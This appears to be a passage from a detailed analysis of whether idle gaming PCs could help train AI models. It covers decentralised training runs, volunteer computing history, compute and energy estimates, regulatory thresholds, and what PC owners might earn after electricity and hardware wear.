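| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion weights | Up to 14 approved sites at once | Data-centre GPUs, 8 H100s per site | 1 trillion tokens |
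| Consilience (2025) | 40 billion | Approved participants only | Not given | 1.2 trillion tokens |
| INTELLECT-2 (2025) | 32 billion | More than 800 machines | Mixed, with a central cluster for weight updates | 285,000 maths and coding problems |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72 billion | Up to 20 at once, at least 70 in total | Data-centre GPUs, at least 8 B200s each | 1.1 trillion tokens |
| Pluralis-8B (2026) | 8.6 billion | About 60 at once, 330 machines in total | Mostly gaming and workstation cards, plus Pluralis's own machines | 500 billion tokens |

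#### Runs on data-centre hardware

The company Prime Intellect trained its INTELLECT-1 model using DiLoCo with 100 local steps and 8-bit updates. The machines trained for about 38 minutes at a time, then spent about eight minutes exchanging updates. Lidin and colleagues tested the model on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores 25%. It scored 32.7%, while Meta's conventionally trained Llama 2 model with 7 billion weights scored 41.7%. However, Meta had trained its model on twice as many tokens, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of decentralised training.

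Consilience comes from Nous Research, another AI company, and ran on its Psyche network. The version that Lidin and colleagues tested scored 24.2% on the same exam, no better than guessing, although Nous Research was still training the model.

Covenant-72B did much better. It scored 67.1%, slightly above the 65.6% of the 70-billion-weight Llama 2 model, which Meta had trained on nearly twice as much text. On some other tests it was a few points behind. This is good evidence that DiLoCo-style training with heavy compression can produce a competent large model, though Llama 2 dates from 2023. Covenant AI organised the run on its Templar network and let anyone join who had a machine with eight of Nvidia's B200 chips. Such a machine costs hundreds of thousands of dollars.

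The connections may not have been like home ones either. Lidin and colleagues report that an exchange took 70 seconds, with maximum speeds of 110 "Mb/s" for uploads and 500 for downloads. A compressed update for 72 billion weights is about 2 GB, and each participant had to download everyone else's. With 20 participants and a download speed of 500 megabits per second, this would take about ten minutes. The reported 70 seconds fits much better if "Mb/s" means megabytes per second, which would make the download speed 4 gigabits per second.

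#### Runs on consumer cards

Volunteers have contributed consumer hardware to smaller projects for years. In one early run, according to *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026), they finished in 22 days what would have taken a server with eight data-centre GPUs more than three months. In a 2025 run called Node0, Pluralis trained a model with 7.5 billion weights through a volunteer network. The machines exchanged compressed gradients at every step, and Avraham and colleagues write that exchanging them so often became the main bottleneck.

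The next run, Pluralis-8B, is the closest thing yet to a test of Microsoft's idea. It lasted 40 days, from 14 May to 23 June 2026. Pluralis split the model's layers into seven groups and admitted only consumer and workstation cards, plus one data-centre model, the L40S. Of the volunteers' machines, 55% used one of two gaming cards, the RTX 4090 or the RTX 5090.

The run worked despite constant turnover, with 669 arrivals and 607 departures. Per unit of rated computing power, the system processed 63% as many tokens as a conventional H100 cluster. Avraham and colleagues also trained a reference model on a single cluster for the first 27,000 of the 60,000 steps, and its error was only slightly lower. This shows that unreliable machines did little harm, but because the reference used the same compression, the comparison doesn't measure how much harm the compression did.

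Ordinary gaming PCs could not have joined Pluralis's training run, which required 24 GB of graphics memory, 80 GB of main memory and a download speed of 200 megabits per second. A gaming PC usually has 16 or 32 GB of main memory. Half of the machines in the run had at least 504 GB, which suggests that many of the "consumer" graphics cards were in workstations or rented servers rather than home PCs.

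Pluralis also did much of the work itself. Its own machines ran the first and last groups of layers, which accounted for about 30% of the pooled computing power, and it kept four more machines on each of the five groups in between. Only these machines averaged the weights, because a volunteer who left partway through would have spoiled the round for everyone.

The volunteers stayed much longer than a gaming PC could. About 60 were connected at once over five weeks, and there were 607 departures, so the average stay was about three and a half days. A new machine usually had to follow the run for 500 steps before its results counted, which took about seven hours at 50 seconds a step. The gaming PC in the previous section's example was free from 22:30 until 07:15, so it would have contributed for less than two hours. A DiLoCo-style task avoids this delay, because each PC starts from a fresh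 copy of the model.

Pluralis admitted only 208 of the 612 internet addresses that asked to join, mostly because the run was full. More machines would have meant more copies of each group of layers, and these copies drift apart between exchanges. In smaller tests, learning slowed markedly when fewer than about 85% of the machines completed each round of averaging. No run in the table had more than about 60 outside machines updating the weights of one model at the same time, so Microsoft would be trying something untested if it used thousands.

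### How far could it scale?

Epoch AI concluded in December 2025 that bandwidth would probably not limit decentralised training any time soon. Its estimate started from INTELLECT-1, which used only two basic techniques. If INTELLECT-1 had used 4-bit updates and left out three-quarters of the entries, the same connections could in theory have supported a model eight times as large. Developers normally increase the training data along with the model, so a model that size would get about 64 times as much computing. A few months later, Covenant-72B was seven times as large as INTELLECT-1 and spent far less time on exchanges, so the estimate has held up well, at least on size.

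Epoch AI was less optimistic about how much computing power such projects could gather. The largest decentralised training runs had used about a thousandth of the computing power used to train the leading models of the time. Their computing power had grown about twentyfold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for leading models, and at those rates they would catch up in about five and a half years.

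It doubted that this growth could last, and compared decentralised training with two other networks:

- Folding@home, in which volunteers' computers simulate proteins, reached 2.4 × 10¹⁸ operations per second at its peak. In 100 days, a network of that size could do about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, enough to train a model of GPT-4's generation.
- Bitcoin's network contains about $30 billion of equipment. The same money spent on AI hardware could support a run of about 3 × 10²⁷ operations, which would still have been among the largest at the end of 2025.

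These comparisons suggest that networks could grow by a factor of 30 to 3,000. Epoch AI expected that growth to take three to six years and did not expect networks to reach the level of the leading models this decade. The 2026 runs give some support to its caution. By the usual estimate of six operations per weight per token, Covenant-72B used about 5 × 10²³ operations and Pluralis-8B used 3 × 10²². Both are within or below the range that Epoch AI recorded for earlier runs, so neither continued the twentyfold growth, although a larger project may have done so.

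Bitcoin is also a poor guide to Microsoft's proposal, and Folding@home is a much closer comparison. Bitcoin's operators bought specialised machines to earn money, whereas gamers bought their graphics cards to play games and would lend them only part of the time.

Epoch AI also thought that leading AI companies were unlikely to train over the internet, since they can afford more efficient data centres. When these companies spread training out, they are more likely to connect their own sites. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* sketches a 10-gigawatt run across a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart. The sites would be dedicated buildings full of identical chips, which have almost nothing in common with gaming PCs. If Microsoft did use its customers' machines, it would probably be for smaller jobs.

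### Which jobs suit home PCs?

Home PCs suit jobs that fit on one graphics card, need little uploading and can survive interruptions. The one-billion-weight example shows that training a small model from scratch can meet these conditions, at least on better-equipped PCs.

Fine-tuning, which means training an existing model a little further, for example on medical texts or a company's own documents, is easier than training from scratch. It needs far fewer steps, and the developer can keep the original weights fixed and train only a small set of added ones. Suppose a developer adds 20 million weights to a model with 8 billion, stored at 4 bits each. The original weights take up 4 GB and training the added ones takes about 0.3 GB, so fine-tuning can fit on an 8 GB card if the batches are small. An update for the added weights is 40 MB at 16 bits per weight, which takes 16 seconds to upload at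 20 megabits per second.

Fine-tuning all of a model's weights over slow connections also looks feasible. *Communication-Efficient LLM Adaptation over Decentralized GPU Meshes* describes a system for consumer-grade GPUs that trains continuously with compressed data while a slower, uncompressed process corrects the training in the background. Models trained this way matched or beat those trained without compression in tests that included adapting a model to a new subject and improving its reasoning.

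Home PCs are probably best suited to generating attempts for reinforcement learning, as in Pluralis's experiment with Macs. The PC only has to run the model, so it needs no gradients or running averages, and a one-billion-weight model takes up 2 GB instead of 16, plus some working space. The PC also downloads much more data than it uploads, which suits home connections because they usually download much faster than they upload. Downloading 2 GB of new weights takes under three minutes at 100 megabits per second. The PC sends back text, which is about 40 kilobytes for an attempt of 10,000 tokens.

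*INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) used this method on a much larger scale. Outside machines attempted maths and coding problems, and a central cluster that Prime Intellect trusted used the results to adjust the model's weights. The outside machines did about 4.5 times as much computing as the cluster. The model's success rate on the training problems rose clearly over the two-week project, but the model didn't learn to keep its answers to a requested length, the project's second aim. Prime Intellect later trained INTELLECT-3 in a centralised setting, according to Epoch AI.

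Jaghouar and colleagues write that the outside machines can use consumer GPUs, but a typical gaming PC could not have run this model. Its 32 billion weights took up 62 GB, and even an RTX 5090 has only 32 GB of memory. Sending out each new version took 14 minutes on average, at about 590 megabits per second. At 100 megabits per second it would take 83 minutes. The cluster updated the model about every 22 minutes, so the weights would be nearly four versions old before the PC made its first attempt. In a test with a 1.5-billion-weight model, a lag of up to four versions did no harm. A home PC's lag would therefore be close to the longest they tested if the model had 32 billion weights, but well within the tested range if it had a few billion.

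## How much computing power could idle gaming PCs add?

A million gaming PCs, each training for eight hours a day, could do roughly the work of 8,300 H100s, the Nvidia chip that AI companies were buying in bulk in 2023 and 2024. That is plenty for small models, but Microsoft could supply the same computing with less than 1% of the data-centre capacity it adds in a year. The total depends mostly on how many PC owners take part, and science projects have been recruiting PC owners since 1999.

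### The record of volunteer computing

SETI@home launched in May 1999 and peaked at about a million active participants during a year of heavy media coverage, according to *SETI@home* (2025), a technical account of the project. Participation then slowly declined. Between 2006 and 2020, the number of active computers fell from 350,000 to 140,000, but the project's total speed rose sixfold because home computers got faster and many had GPUs by then. Over its lifetime, the project performed about 6 × 10²³ operations, slightly more than were used to train Covenant-72B.

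BOINC, the software that SETI@home adopted in 2005, also serves many other projects. Anderson (2019), in *BOINC*, counted about 700,000 active devices with 560,000 GPUs, which together averaged 9.3 × 10¹⁶ operations per second. Anderson, who led BOINC's development, thought the potential was thousands of times greater, in the hundreds of quintillions (10¹⁸) of operations per second. He cited the more than 2 billion desktops and laptops in the world, studies suggesting that 5% to 10% of people who heard about volunteer computing took part, and the availability of participants' PCs about 60% of the time. The number of active devices he counted was equal to only about 0.035% of 2 billion.

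Folding@home briefly did much better when it turned to the coronavirus in early 2020, growing from about 30,000 active devices to over a million in less than three months. Zimmerman, Porter and colleagues (2021) estimate in *SARS-CoV-2 Simulations Go Exascale to Capture Spike Opening and Reveal Cryptic Pockets* that it peaked at 1.01 × 10¹⁸ operations per second, five times the peak speed of the fastest supercomputer then available. About 280,000 GPUs were running at the time. The estimate is deliberately low, since it treats every chip as slower than a card released before 2015. Epoch AI's figure of 2.4 × 10¹⁸ uses a different scale, on which the same work counts roughly double.

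By the end of October 2025, Folding@home had fallen to 1.3 × 10¹⁶ operations per second, little more than 1% of its peak. Graphics cards had become much faster since the peak, so the number of machines probably fell by an even larger share.

Other projects are small too. GPUGRID (2026), a biomedical project that runs on graphics cards, lists 1,754 active computers, and the astronomy project MilkyWay@home lists 11,618 that run Windows. Volunteers may add very little for an organisation that has its own large computing centres. *Software and computing for Run 3 of the ATLAS experiment* (2024) reports that BOINC contributes about 1% of the CPU capacity available to ATLAS, a large experiment at CERN's particle collider.

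### Why science projects were easier to spread

SETI@home's servers cut radio recordings into pieces, each covering 107 seconds of a narrow band of frequencies. A home computer could search one piece without results from any other computer. The most widely used version of the program for Nvidia cards typically took nine minutes per piece, and the CPU version took more than two hours. Folding@home's simulations were also independent of each other. Zimmerman and colleagues write that a volunteer's machine contacted the servers only at the start and end of a task, which lasted from tens of minutes to a few days.

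Training needs far more communication than SETI@home did. SETI@home outgrew a 100-megabit connection and rented one of 1 gigabit per second, or less than 3 kilobits per second for each of its 350,000 computers. A PC training the one-billion-weight model from the previous section, with a 0.5 GB update every 20 minutes, would upload at more than a thousand times that rate.

Anderson writes that volunteer computing suits large batches of jobs where the overall rate of completion matters more than how soon any one job finishes. It is less suitable when a job needs extreme amounts of memory or a lot of communication relative to its computing. Generating attempts for reinforcement learning therefore suits home PCs better than ordinary training does.

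### Idle computers with a single owner

Apple has built a system that runs AI jobs on its teams' unused Macs. Li, Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Minions*, describe how it works:

1. A server splits each job into subtasks and lists them in a database.
2. A Mac running the Minions software requests a subtask, and the database makes sure that no other Mac gets the same one.
3. The Mac downloads the input, along with the AI model if it has no copy yet, and does the work on its own GPU.
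4. It uploads the result to cloud storage. While working, it also sends the server a signal every five minutes.
5. If the signals stop because the Mac has gone to sleep, lost its connection or been needed by its user, a monitoring program releases the subtask to another Mac.

Unlike Microsoft's proposed coordinator, Apple's server doesn't have to predict when a machine will be free, because only available Macs request work. Staff can also choose which team's jobs their Macs do first. People recruit colleagues informally, by asking them on Slack to run the software for a while.

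Some jobs that had waited more than ten hours for a GPU in Apple's central clusters can often start within minutes on Minions. This is good evidence that idle machines can shorten a queue, but Li and colleagues don't report how many Macs took part or how much work they did, so it doesn't show how much capacity the machines add. They put the infrastructure cost at zero, which leaves out electricity. Minions only runs models that are already trained, though Li and colleagues plan to add training later.

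The film-sound studio Skywalker Sound has already trained models this way. It owns more than 200 identical Mac Studios, and Sasso, Fiegel and colleagues (2026), in *MCCL*, estimate that at least 100 are idle for 12 hours a night. In a test with 24 Macs, an image model with 113.5 million weights trained 23 times as fast as on one. The researchers calculate that 100 Macs could match about 18 A100s, Nvidia's data-centre chip from 2020, or nine A100s running day and night. Renting the equivalent would cost about $200,000 a year. The comparison excludes electricity and time lost when somebody needs a Mac back.

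The studio's network makes this possible. The Macs exchanged 454 MB of gradients in every step, and a step took about 1.3 seconds. Using 24 Macs instead of one added only 55 milliseconds to each step over the studio's 10-gigabit cables. Sending the same gradients once over a home connection that uploads at 20 megabits per second would take three minutes.

Apple and Skywalker Sound also know what hardware they have, can install whatever software they like, and benefit from the electricity they pay for. Microsoft would have none of these advantages with a stranger's gaming PC. Even inside Apple, Li and colleagues found that people worried about confidential data on machines outside their own part of the company, so Minions lets teams keep separate pools.

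### Estimating the total

The daily total is the number of PCs, times the rated speed of each card, times the seconds it trains, times the share of its rated speed that becomes useful work. Take one million cards rated at 50 trillion operations per second, used for eight hours a day at 20% efficiency:

1,000,000 × 50 trillion × 28,800 × 0.2 = 2.9 × 10²³ operations a day

These PCs would do as many operations in about two days as SETI@home did in two decades, though AI training uses less precise arithmetic, which GPUs can do faster.

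The 20% efficiency figure is fairly generous. Large training runs in data centres reach about 40% of their chips' rated speed. Pluralis-8B processed 63% as many tokens as an H100 cluster for the same rated computing power, which suggests an efficiency of about 25%, but its volunteers stayed for days at a time, and gamers would interrupt training far more often. In 2018, new PCs had a peak speed of over 3 trillion operations per second, while the average device on BOINC, a volunteer computing platform, delivered 0.13 trillion, or about 4% of that. By comparison, eight hours a day at 20% is equivalent to 6.7% around the clock.

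The example PC in the second section contributed eight hours only because its owner left it on all night. If every owner switched off at bedtime, as in the other version of that example, each PC would contribute half an hour and the total would be one-sixteenth as large.

The number of suitable PCs is also uncertain. Valve reported that its Steam games store had 132 million monthly players in 2021. Suppose 60 million of them now have a graphics card with at least 8 GB of memory. The RTX 4060, a common mid-range card, is rated at about 30 trillion operations per second for the 16-bit arithmetic used in training, so 50 trillion is too high for a typical card. The table uses 30 trillion and keeps the eight hours and the 20%.

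| Share taking part | PCs | Operations per day | Equivalent in H100s | Time to reach 10²⁵ | Time to reach 10²⁶ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.035% (BOINC's share of PCs in 2018) | 21,000 | 3.6 × 10²¹ | 100 | 7.5 years | 75 years |
| 1% | 600,000 | 1.0 × 10²³ | 3,000 | 96 days | 2.6 years |
| 5% | 3 million | 5.2 × 10²³ | 15,000 | 19 days | 193 days |
| 10% | 6 million | 1.0 × 10²⁴ | 30,000 | 10 days | 96 days |

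The total varies almost 300-fold between the top and bottom rows, far more than any plausible change in card speed or efficiency would cause. Microsoft's big advantage over the science projects is that it could tell nearly every Windows user about the scheme. If 5% to 10% of them joined, as in the studies that Anderson cites, the lower rows would be realistic. But those studies concerned people who donated computing power to science, and PC owners may be less willing to help a large company train AI.

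Rewards could change that. *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem* (2024) contrasts volunteer projects with Bitcoin and Ethereum, whose paid participants supplied far more computing power. Ethereum is the better comparison because its miners relied mainly on graphics cards until the network stopped mining in September 2022. At its peak, the network was about as fast as 15 million or more RTX 3070s, although many of the cards were in purpose-built mining rooms. People bought and ran them because mining earned more than the electricity cost, and it is far from clear that Microsoft's credits would be worth more than the electricity used to earn them.

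Phones would probably add little, although Microsoft's application covers them. BOINC uses a phone only when it is plugged in and fully charged, and Android devices did 0.4% of SETI@home's computing.

### Leading models and legal thresholds

Epoch AI has estimated that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train Grok 4, which came out in July 2025. The million PCs in the first estimate would take almost five years to do that many, and the six million in the table's last row would take 16 months. Leading models have probably grown since Grok 4.

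These times assume that one training run could use all the PCs, which nobody has come close to demonstrating. A model small enough to fit on a gaming card wouldn't need that many. Training a one-billion-weight model on a trillion tokens takes 6 × 10²¹ operations, by the usual rule of six operations per weight per token, so the million PCs could in principle complete 48 such runs a day. Using 10²⁵ operations on a single model of that size would take about 1,700 trillion tokens, more than a hundred times the 15 trillion on which Meta trained Llama 3. Home PCs could therefore supply a great deal of computing and still not train a single very large model.

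The distinction matters for regulation because the legal thresholds apply to each model separately. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose systemic risk once its training has used more than 10²⁵ operations, and its developer has extra duties, such as assessing risks and reporting serious incidents. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act set their threshold for a frontier model at 10²⁶ operations. If the million PCs could all work on one model, they would reach the EU threshold in 35 days and the American one in just under a year. Spreading the work over a million homes wouldn't exempt the model, because the thresholds are based on the total number of operations.

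Microsoft would know when a run was approaching a threshold. Its coordinator would hand out every task and would have to record the work to award credits, so Microsoft could easily add up the operations. Microsoft could also stop the run by sending no more tasks. The "No-Off Problem" in the title of *Protocol Learning* concerns the opposite case, in which a model belongs to a network that no single party can shut down. Microsoft would know less if it sold the computing to outside developers, because a developer could do part of the training elsewhere and only the developer would then know the total.

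### Compared with Microsoft's data centres

An H100 is rated at about 10¹⁵ operations per second. At 40% efficiency it does 3.5 × 10¹⁹ a day, as much as 120 of the PCs in the first estimate, so a million PCs equal about 8,300 H100s. According to *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem*, Meta alone planned to have bought 350,000 H100s by the end of 2024, and Folding@home's peak speed was about a three-hundredth of those chips' combined speed. The gap is partly due to the H100 figure being for less precise arithmetic than the Folding@home figure, but even a tenfold correction would leave a gap of about thirtyfold.

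An H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts of power, including its share of the server and the cooling, so the 8,300 H100s equivalent to a million gaming PCs need about 12 megawatts. Microsoft said in July 2025 that it had added more than 2,000 megawatts of data-centre capacity in the previous twelve months. A million gaming PCs would equal about 0.6% of that, and the six million in the table's last row about 2%, though not all of the added capacity was for AI.

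The contribution is also small when measured by cost. Microsoft reported capital spending of $37.5 billion for the last quarter of 2025, or about $400 million a day. If an H100 costs $40,000 with its share of the server, network and building, 8,300 of them cost about $330 million. Microsoft would have to recruit and reward a million households to save less than one day's capital spending.

### Would it ease the shortage of chips, power and sites?

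Amy Hood, Microsoft's finance chief, told investors in January 2026 that customer demand still exceeded what the company could supply. Three months earlier, its chief executive, Satya Nadella, had said on a podcast that the main problem had become a lack of electricity and of finished buildings close to it, rather than a lack of chips. He said chips could end up in storage because there was nowhere to plug them in.

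Gaming PCs are already built, housed and connected to power, so Microsoft could use them without buying more GPUs or waiting years for a new building or grid connection. This is the best argument for the idea, and Apple's experience supports it on a small scale, since Minions helped most when the central GPUs were full. But a million PCs would equal only 0.6% of one year's expansion, which would do little to relieve Microsoft's shortage. They might still be useful for small jobs that would otherwise wait in a queue.

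Home training would also use more electricity than training on H100s. A PC with a card rated at 50 trillion operations per second draws about 300 watts while training, including the processor, memory and power supply losses. At 20% efficiency, it does 33 billion useful operations per joule. The H100 does 286 billion per joule, based on 400 trillion useful operations per second at 1,400 watts.

| | Gaming PC | H100 in a data centre |
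| --- | --- | --- |
| Rated speed, operations per second | 50 trillion | 1,000 trillion |
| Efficiency | 20% | 40% |
| Power, including the rest of the machine and any cooling | 300 watts | 1,400 watts |
| Useful operations per joule | 33 billion | 286 billion |
| Electricity for 10²⁵ operations | 83 gigawatt-hours | 10 gigawatt-hours |

On these assumptions, the data centre is almost nine times as efficient as the PC. If the PC also reached 40% of its rated speed, the data centre would still be about four times as efficient, and chips newer than the H100 are even more efficient. The gap is smaller for a PC that would have been on anyway, because training adds only about 200 watts. But most of the useful hours are at night, when many owners would otherwise turn their PCs off.

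A million PCs training at the same time would draw about 300 megawatts. That load would be spread over existing household connections, mostly at night when demand is low, so Microsoft might not need a new grid connection. Power stations would still have to generate the extra electricity.

Anderson argues that home computing may not use more energy overall than data centres, because data centres use power for cooling and most homes don't. In a cool climate, a PC's heat also helps to warm the house, so its net energy use may be zero. The cooling argument is now weak, because cooling and other overheads add perhaps 10% to 20% to the computers' electricity use in an efficient modern data centre. The 1,400 watts in the table already include these overheads.

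The heating argument is better, but it depends on the home and the season. In a room with an electric radiator, a 300-watt PC can replace 300 watts of heating, so the training uses no extra energy. A heat pump typically delivers about three units of heat per unit of electricity, so the same PC would save only 100 watts. In summer the heat has no use, and a home with air conditioning needs extra power to remove it.

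## Would PC owners earn more than it costs them?

PC owners probably wouldn't profit if Microsoft paid them the market rental rate for their computing. An American with a mid-range gaming PC might make a few dollars a year in profit, but most British and German owners would lose money because their electricity costs about twice as much.

Microsoft's application suggests that owners could exchange their credits for software, use of the trained model or money, but the company has named no rate. IBTimes UK called the idea a potential source of extra income. Reddit users were more doubtful, and 松本 reports that some asked whether Microsoft would really pay enough to cover the electricity and the wear on the hardware. Their question comes down to a subtraction:

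net gain = value of credits − extra electricity − expected wear

### Electricity

The PC in the previous section draws about 300 watts while training. Its owner pays for all 300 watts if the PC would otherwise have been off, but only for the 200 watts that training adds if it would have been on anyway. At the midpoint of 250 watts, eight hours of training use 2 kilowatt-hours (kWh).

| | Price per kWh | Cost per day | Cost per month | Cost per hour of training, in US cents |
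| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States | $0.18 | $0.36 | $11 | 4.5 |
| United Kingdom | £0.27 | £0.54 | £16 | 9.0 |
| Germany | €0.38 | €0.76 | €23 | 11.0 |

The prices are rounded averages for households in 2025 and early 2026, and the last column assumes $1.33 to the pound and $1.16 to the euro. Individual bills vary a lot. Some British suppliers sell night-time electricity to owners of electric cars for less than 10 pence per kWh, which would cut the cost of overnight training by about two-thirds.

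The heating savings from the previous section would lower these costs in winter, but by less at night, when many people turn the heating down. A British home with a gas boiler would save at most about a quarter, because gas is much cheaper than electricity. A home that uses a heat pump for five months and air conditioning for three would pay only about 6% less over the year than the table shows, assuming that removing the PC's heat in summer takes a third as much electricity as the PC uses.

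### What existing services pay

Several companies already pay people for the use of their graphics cards. Vast.ai runs a marketplace where owners set a price and customers rent their machines by the hour. In *How Much Money Can You Earn Renting Out Your GPU on Vast.ai?* (2026), the company says an RTX 5090, the fastest current gaming card, typically earns its owner $0.30 to $0.60 an hour. A machine with four of them, rented 80% of the time, would bring in $700 to $1,400 a month.

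Those figures come from a recruiting page and leave out electricity. Such a machine draws perhaps 2.5 kilowatts, so its power would cost about $260 a month in the United States and $640 in Germany. A German host at the lower end of the range would have about $60 a month left after paying for electricity, and the four cards cost nearly €10,000.

Gamers would also find it hard to earn the top rates. On Vast.ai's best-paid terms, the host must keep the machine available until the rental contract ends, even if they want to play a game. Interruptible rentals, which a higher bidder can displace, cost 50% to 80% less. If that discount applies to the $0.60 rate, an interruptible hour on an RTX 5090 earns $0.12 to $0.30. Microsoft's system would be even less dependable, because the owner could take the card back at any moment.

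Better evidence on ordinary cards comes from *The Usefulness Gap in Proof-of-Useful-Work* (2026), an independent study of a new cryptocurrency called Pearl and its effect on the rental market. Before Pearl's miners arrived, customers paid about 15 cents an hour for a budget card on Vast.ai and rented about 57% of those on offer. Vast.ai says customers pay about 25% more than hosts receive, so a host would have earned about 12 cents per rented hour. With 57% of cards rented, that averages 6.8 cents for every hour a card was available.

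One owner reported earning about 7 cents an hour per card, first with one card and later with six. In *I Rented Out My GPU for Passive Income*, Hartley (2026) reports earning $11.56 in a week from an RTX 3060 priced at $0.15 an hour. Customers used it for 77 of the 168 hours and not at all on the third day, so it averaged 6.9 cents an hour over the week. In *I Expanded My GPU Rental Fleet to 6 Cards*, Hartley later reported $280 to $340 a month from six cards, or about 7 cents per card per hour, before an estimated $40 to $60 for electricity.

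Nobody has verified these earnings, and parts of Hartley's account are odd. Hartley describes a one-click Windows installer, but Vast.ai's own instructions begin with installing Ubuntu Linux. Hartley also forecasts $50 to $130 a month for a card of this class, but at $0.15 an hour, a card rented around the clock would earn only about $110. Still, 7 cents is a reasonable estimate for budget cards on Vast.ai in early 2026, because Hartley's earnings agree with the independent study. Hartley advises against renting out the card you use every day, as gamers in Microsoft's scheme would be doing.

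At 12 cents per rented hour and 57% occupancy, an American who offered a card for eight hours a night would make about $10 a month after electricity. A British owner would make about $4 and a German $1.40. These figures exclude wear and the power the PC uses while waiting for a customer.

Salad's app is closer to what Microsoft has in mind because it runs jobs on gaming PCs while their owners are away. The company says it has paid out more than $7 million since 2018 and that more than 450,000 GPUs have contributed. That averages about $16 per GPU over the whole period, roughly the cost of six weeks' electricity for the PC in the table above. Many owners probably tried the app briefly and left, so the average is a poor guide to what a committed user can earn, but it suggests that most people who signed up never made much.

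Gaps between jobs may be part of the reason. According to Salad's *Network Monitor*, a help page for owners, cards in low demand outnumber the jobs available, and a machine can be left waiting even when demand for its card is moderate. Owners earn the hourly rate only while a job is running. Salad tells them that the easiest way to earn more is to run the app for longer, but that isn't possible on a PC that is free only at night.

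Salad's customers don't pay enough for it to pay PC owners much more. In late 2025, TechRadar's *You can now rent a $3000 Nvidia RTX 5090 GPU* reported that the card rented for $0.25 an hour on Salad. Unless Salad was subsidising owners, they received less than that. Prices have risen since, so this doesn't necessarily contradict Vast.ai's higher figures from May 2026.

BeeNet, a network that pays owners to run finished AI models, pays by output instead of by the hour. *A Compute Center Anyone Can Join* (2026) puts an owner's share at 70% of the price, or $0.056 per million tokens. A PC would have to produce about 220 tokens a second to cover 4.5 cents an hour of American electricity, and about 550 a second to cover its electricity in Germany. An RTX 5060 Ti, a mid-range card, can read 448 gigabytes a second from its memory. If it runs a model with 8 billion weights at 4 bits each, it has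 to read 4 gigabytes for every token, so it can't produce more than 112 tokens a second for a single user. The owner makes money only if enough requests arrive at once for the card to process several each time it reads the weights.

All of these services pay better than cryptocurrency mining, the older way to make money from an idle graphics card. *GPU Mining is Dead. GPU Hosting is the Future* (2026), a marketing post by the rental company Clore.ai, calculates that an RTX 3060 drawing 120 watts earns $0.15 to $0.25 a day from mining and uses $0.29 of electricity at $0.10 per kWh. At the American price in the table, the electricity would cost $0.52. Clore.ai has an obvious interest in making mining look bad, but the electricity cost is easy to check from the power draw.

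### What Microsoft might pay

Unlike most of Vast.ai's customers, Microsoft has its own data centres, so it would have little reason to pay an owner more than the same computing costs there. On the previous section's assumptions, a PC with a card rated at 50 trillion operations per second, about the speed of an RTX 5060 Ti, does one-fortieth of the useful work of an H100. An hour on the PC should therefore be worth about one-fortieth of the price of an hour on an H100.

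According to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026), the price of an H100 on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. At one-fortieth of that price, an hour on the PC would be worth 4.3 to 5.9 cents. If Microsoft already has an idle H100, the PC's hour would be worth only 2.6 cents, because a chip that costs $40,000 with its share of the building and lasts five years costs about $1.03 an hour including electricity. Vast.ai lists H100s and their successor, the H200, at $4.00 an hour or more at the top of its range, but even at $4.00, the PC's hour would be worth only 10 cents.

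The same method gives 18 to 25 cents an hour for an RTX 5090, which is about four times as fast as the RTX 5060 Ti. Salad's price of 25 cents is at the top of that range, so the method seems to work reasonably well for fast cards. It undervalues slow ones, since customers were paying 15 cents for budget cards that were no faster than an RTX 5060 Ti. People who rent a cheap card often want a whole machine for a small job that would leave most of an H100 idle, and they will pay more per operation to get one. A company splitting one large training job into thousands of pieces would care mostly about the price per operation.

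Microsoft's entry would also change the market price. *The Usefulness Gap in Proof-of-Useful-Work* counted only about 2,000 budget machines on Vast.ai. When Pearl's miners took about 740 of them, the rental price of budget cards rose 38%. Data-centre GPUs, which the miners mostly left alone, rose 15% over the same period, so the study attributes the other 23 percentage points to Pearl. If demand for a few hundred machines can raise the price that much, a million extra PCs would lower it a lot, so today's rates for budget cards are a poor guide to what a mass scheme would pay.

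### Credits for software or the model

Microsoft could offer PC owners more if it paid them in something that costs it very little. Salad already pays partly in kind, with rewards that include game codes and gift cards, according to PC Gamer's *An AI company has been generating porn with gamers' idle GPU time*.

Microsoft could pay owners with a free subscription to Microsoft 365 Personal, which includes Word and Excel. A year's subscription cost ¥21,300 on Amazon's Japanese site when 松本 wrote, or about $140 at 150 yen to the dollar. That would just about cover the electricity for an American owner who trained for eight hours a day, which would cost about $131 a year. But the subscription is worth its full price only to someone who would have bought it anyway, in which case Microsoft loses a sale. To everyone else it is worth less, and perhaps nothing. Microsoft can give an owner $140 of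 value at little cost to itself only if the owner wants the software but had decided against paying for it.

Access to the trained model would probably be worth less. Home PCs are best at training small models, and anyone can already download good small models for free and run them on a gaming card. A model trained on unusual data, such as a company's medical records, might be valuable to a specialist, but not to most gamers.

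### Wear on the card

The expected cost of wear is the price of a replacement multiplied by the extra chance that the card fails because of the training. Replacement prices are high. On 10 November 2026, the price list on Le Comptoir du Hardware started at €275 for an RTX 5060, €359 for an RTX 5060 Ti, €797 for an RTX 5070 Ti and €2,423 for an RTX 5090. It showed prices rising for all but the RTX 5060 Ti.

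The extra chance of failure is much harder to estimate, because the parts of a card age in different ways.

Training for eight hours a night would add 2,920 hours of fan use a year, so training alone would wear out a fan built to last 30,000 hours in about ten years. A replacement fan usually costs much less than a new graphics card.

Memory chips can run hotter than the processor beside them, and training keeps them constantly busy. Dust and dried-out thermal pads make them even hotter, and many owners never check the memory temperature.

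Changes in temperature damage solder joints more than steady warmth does. The chip and the board expand by different amounts when heated, which strains the joints and can eventually crack them. Steady overnight training would heat and cool the card once, much like a single gaming session. But in the earlier example, the PC paused for five minutes between tasks to transfer data, so the card would cool briefly 14 times overnight. As a rough engineering rule, the damage from each cycle grows with the square of the temperature change. If the card cools by 30 °C in each pause, compared with 50 °C after a gaming session, each pause does 36% as much damage, and the night adds about as much damage as five gaming sessions. Microsoft could avoid most of this by downloading the next task while the current one is running.

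#### Evidence from mining cards and data centres

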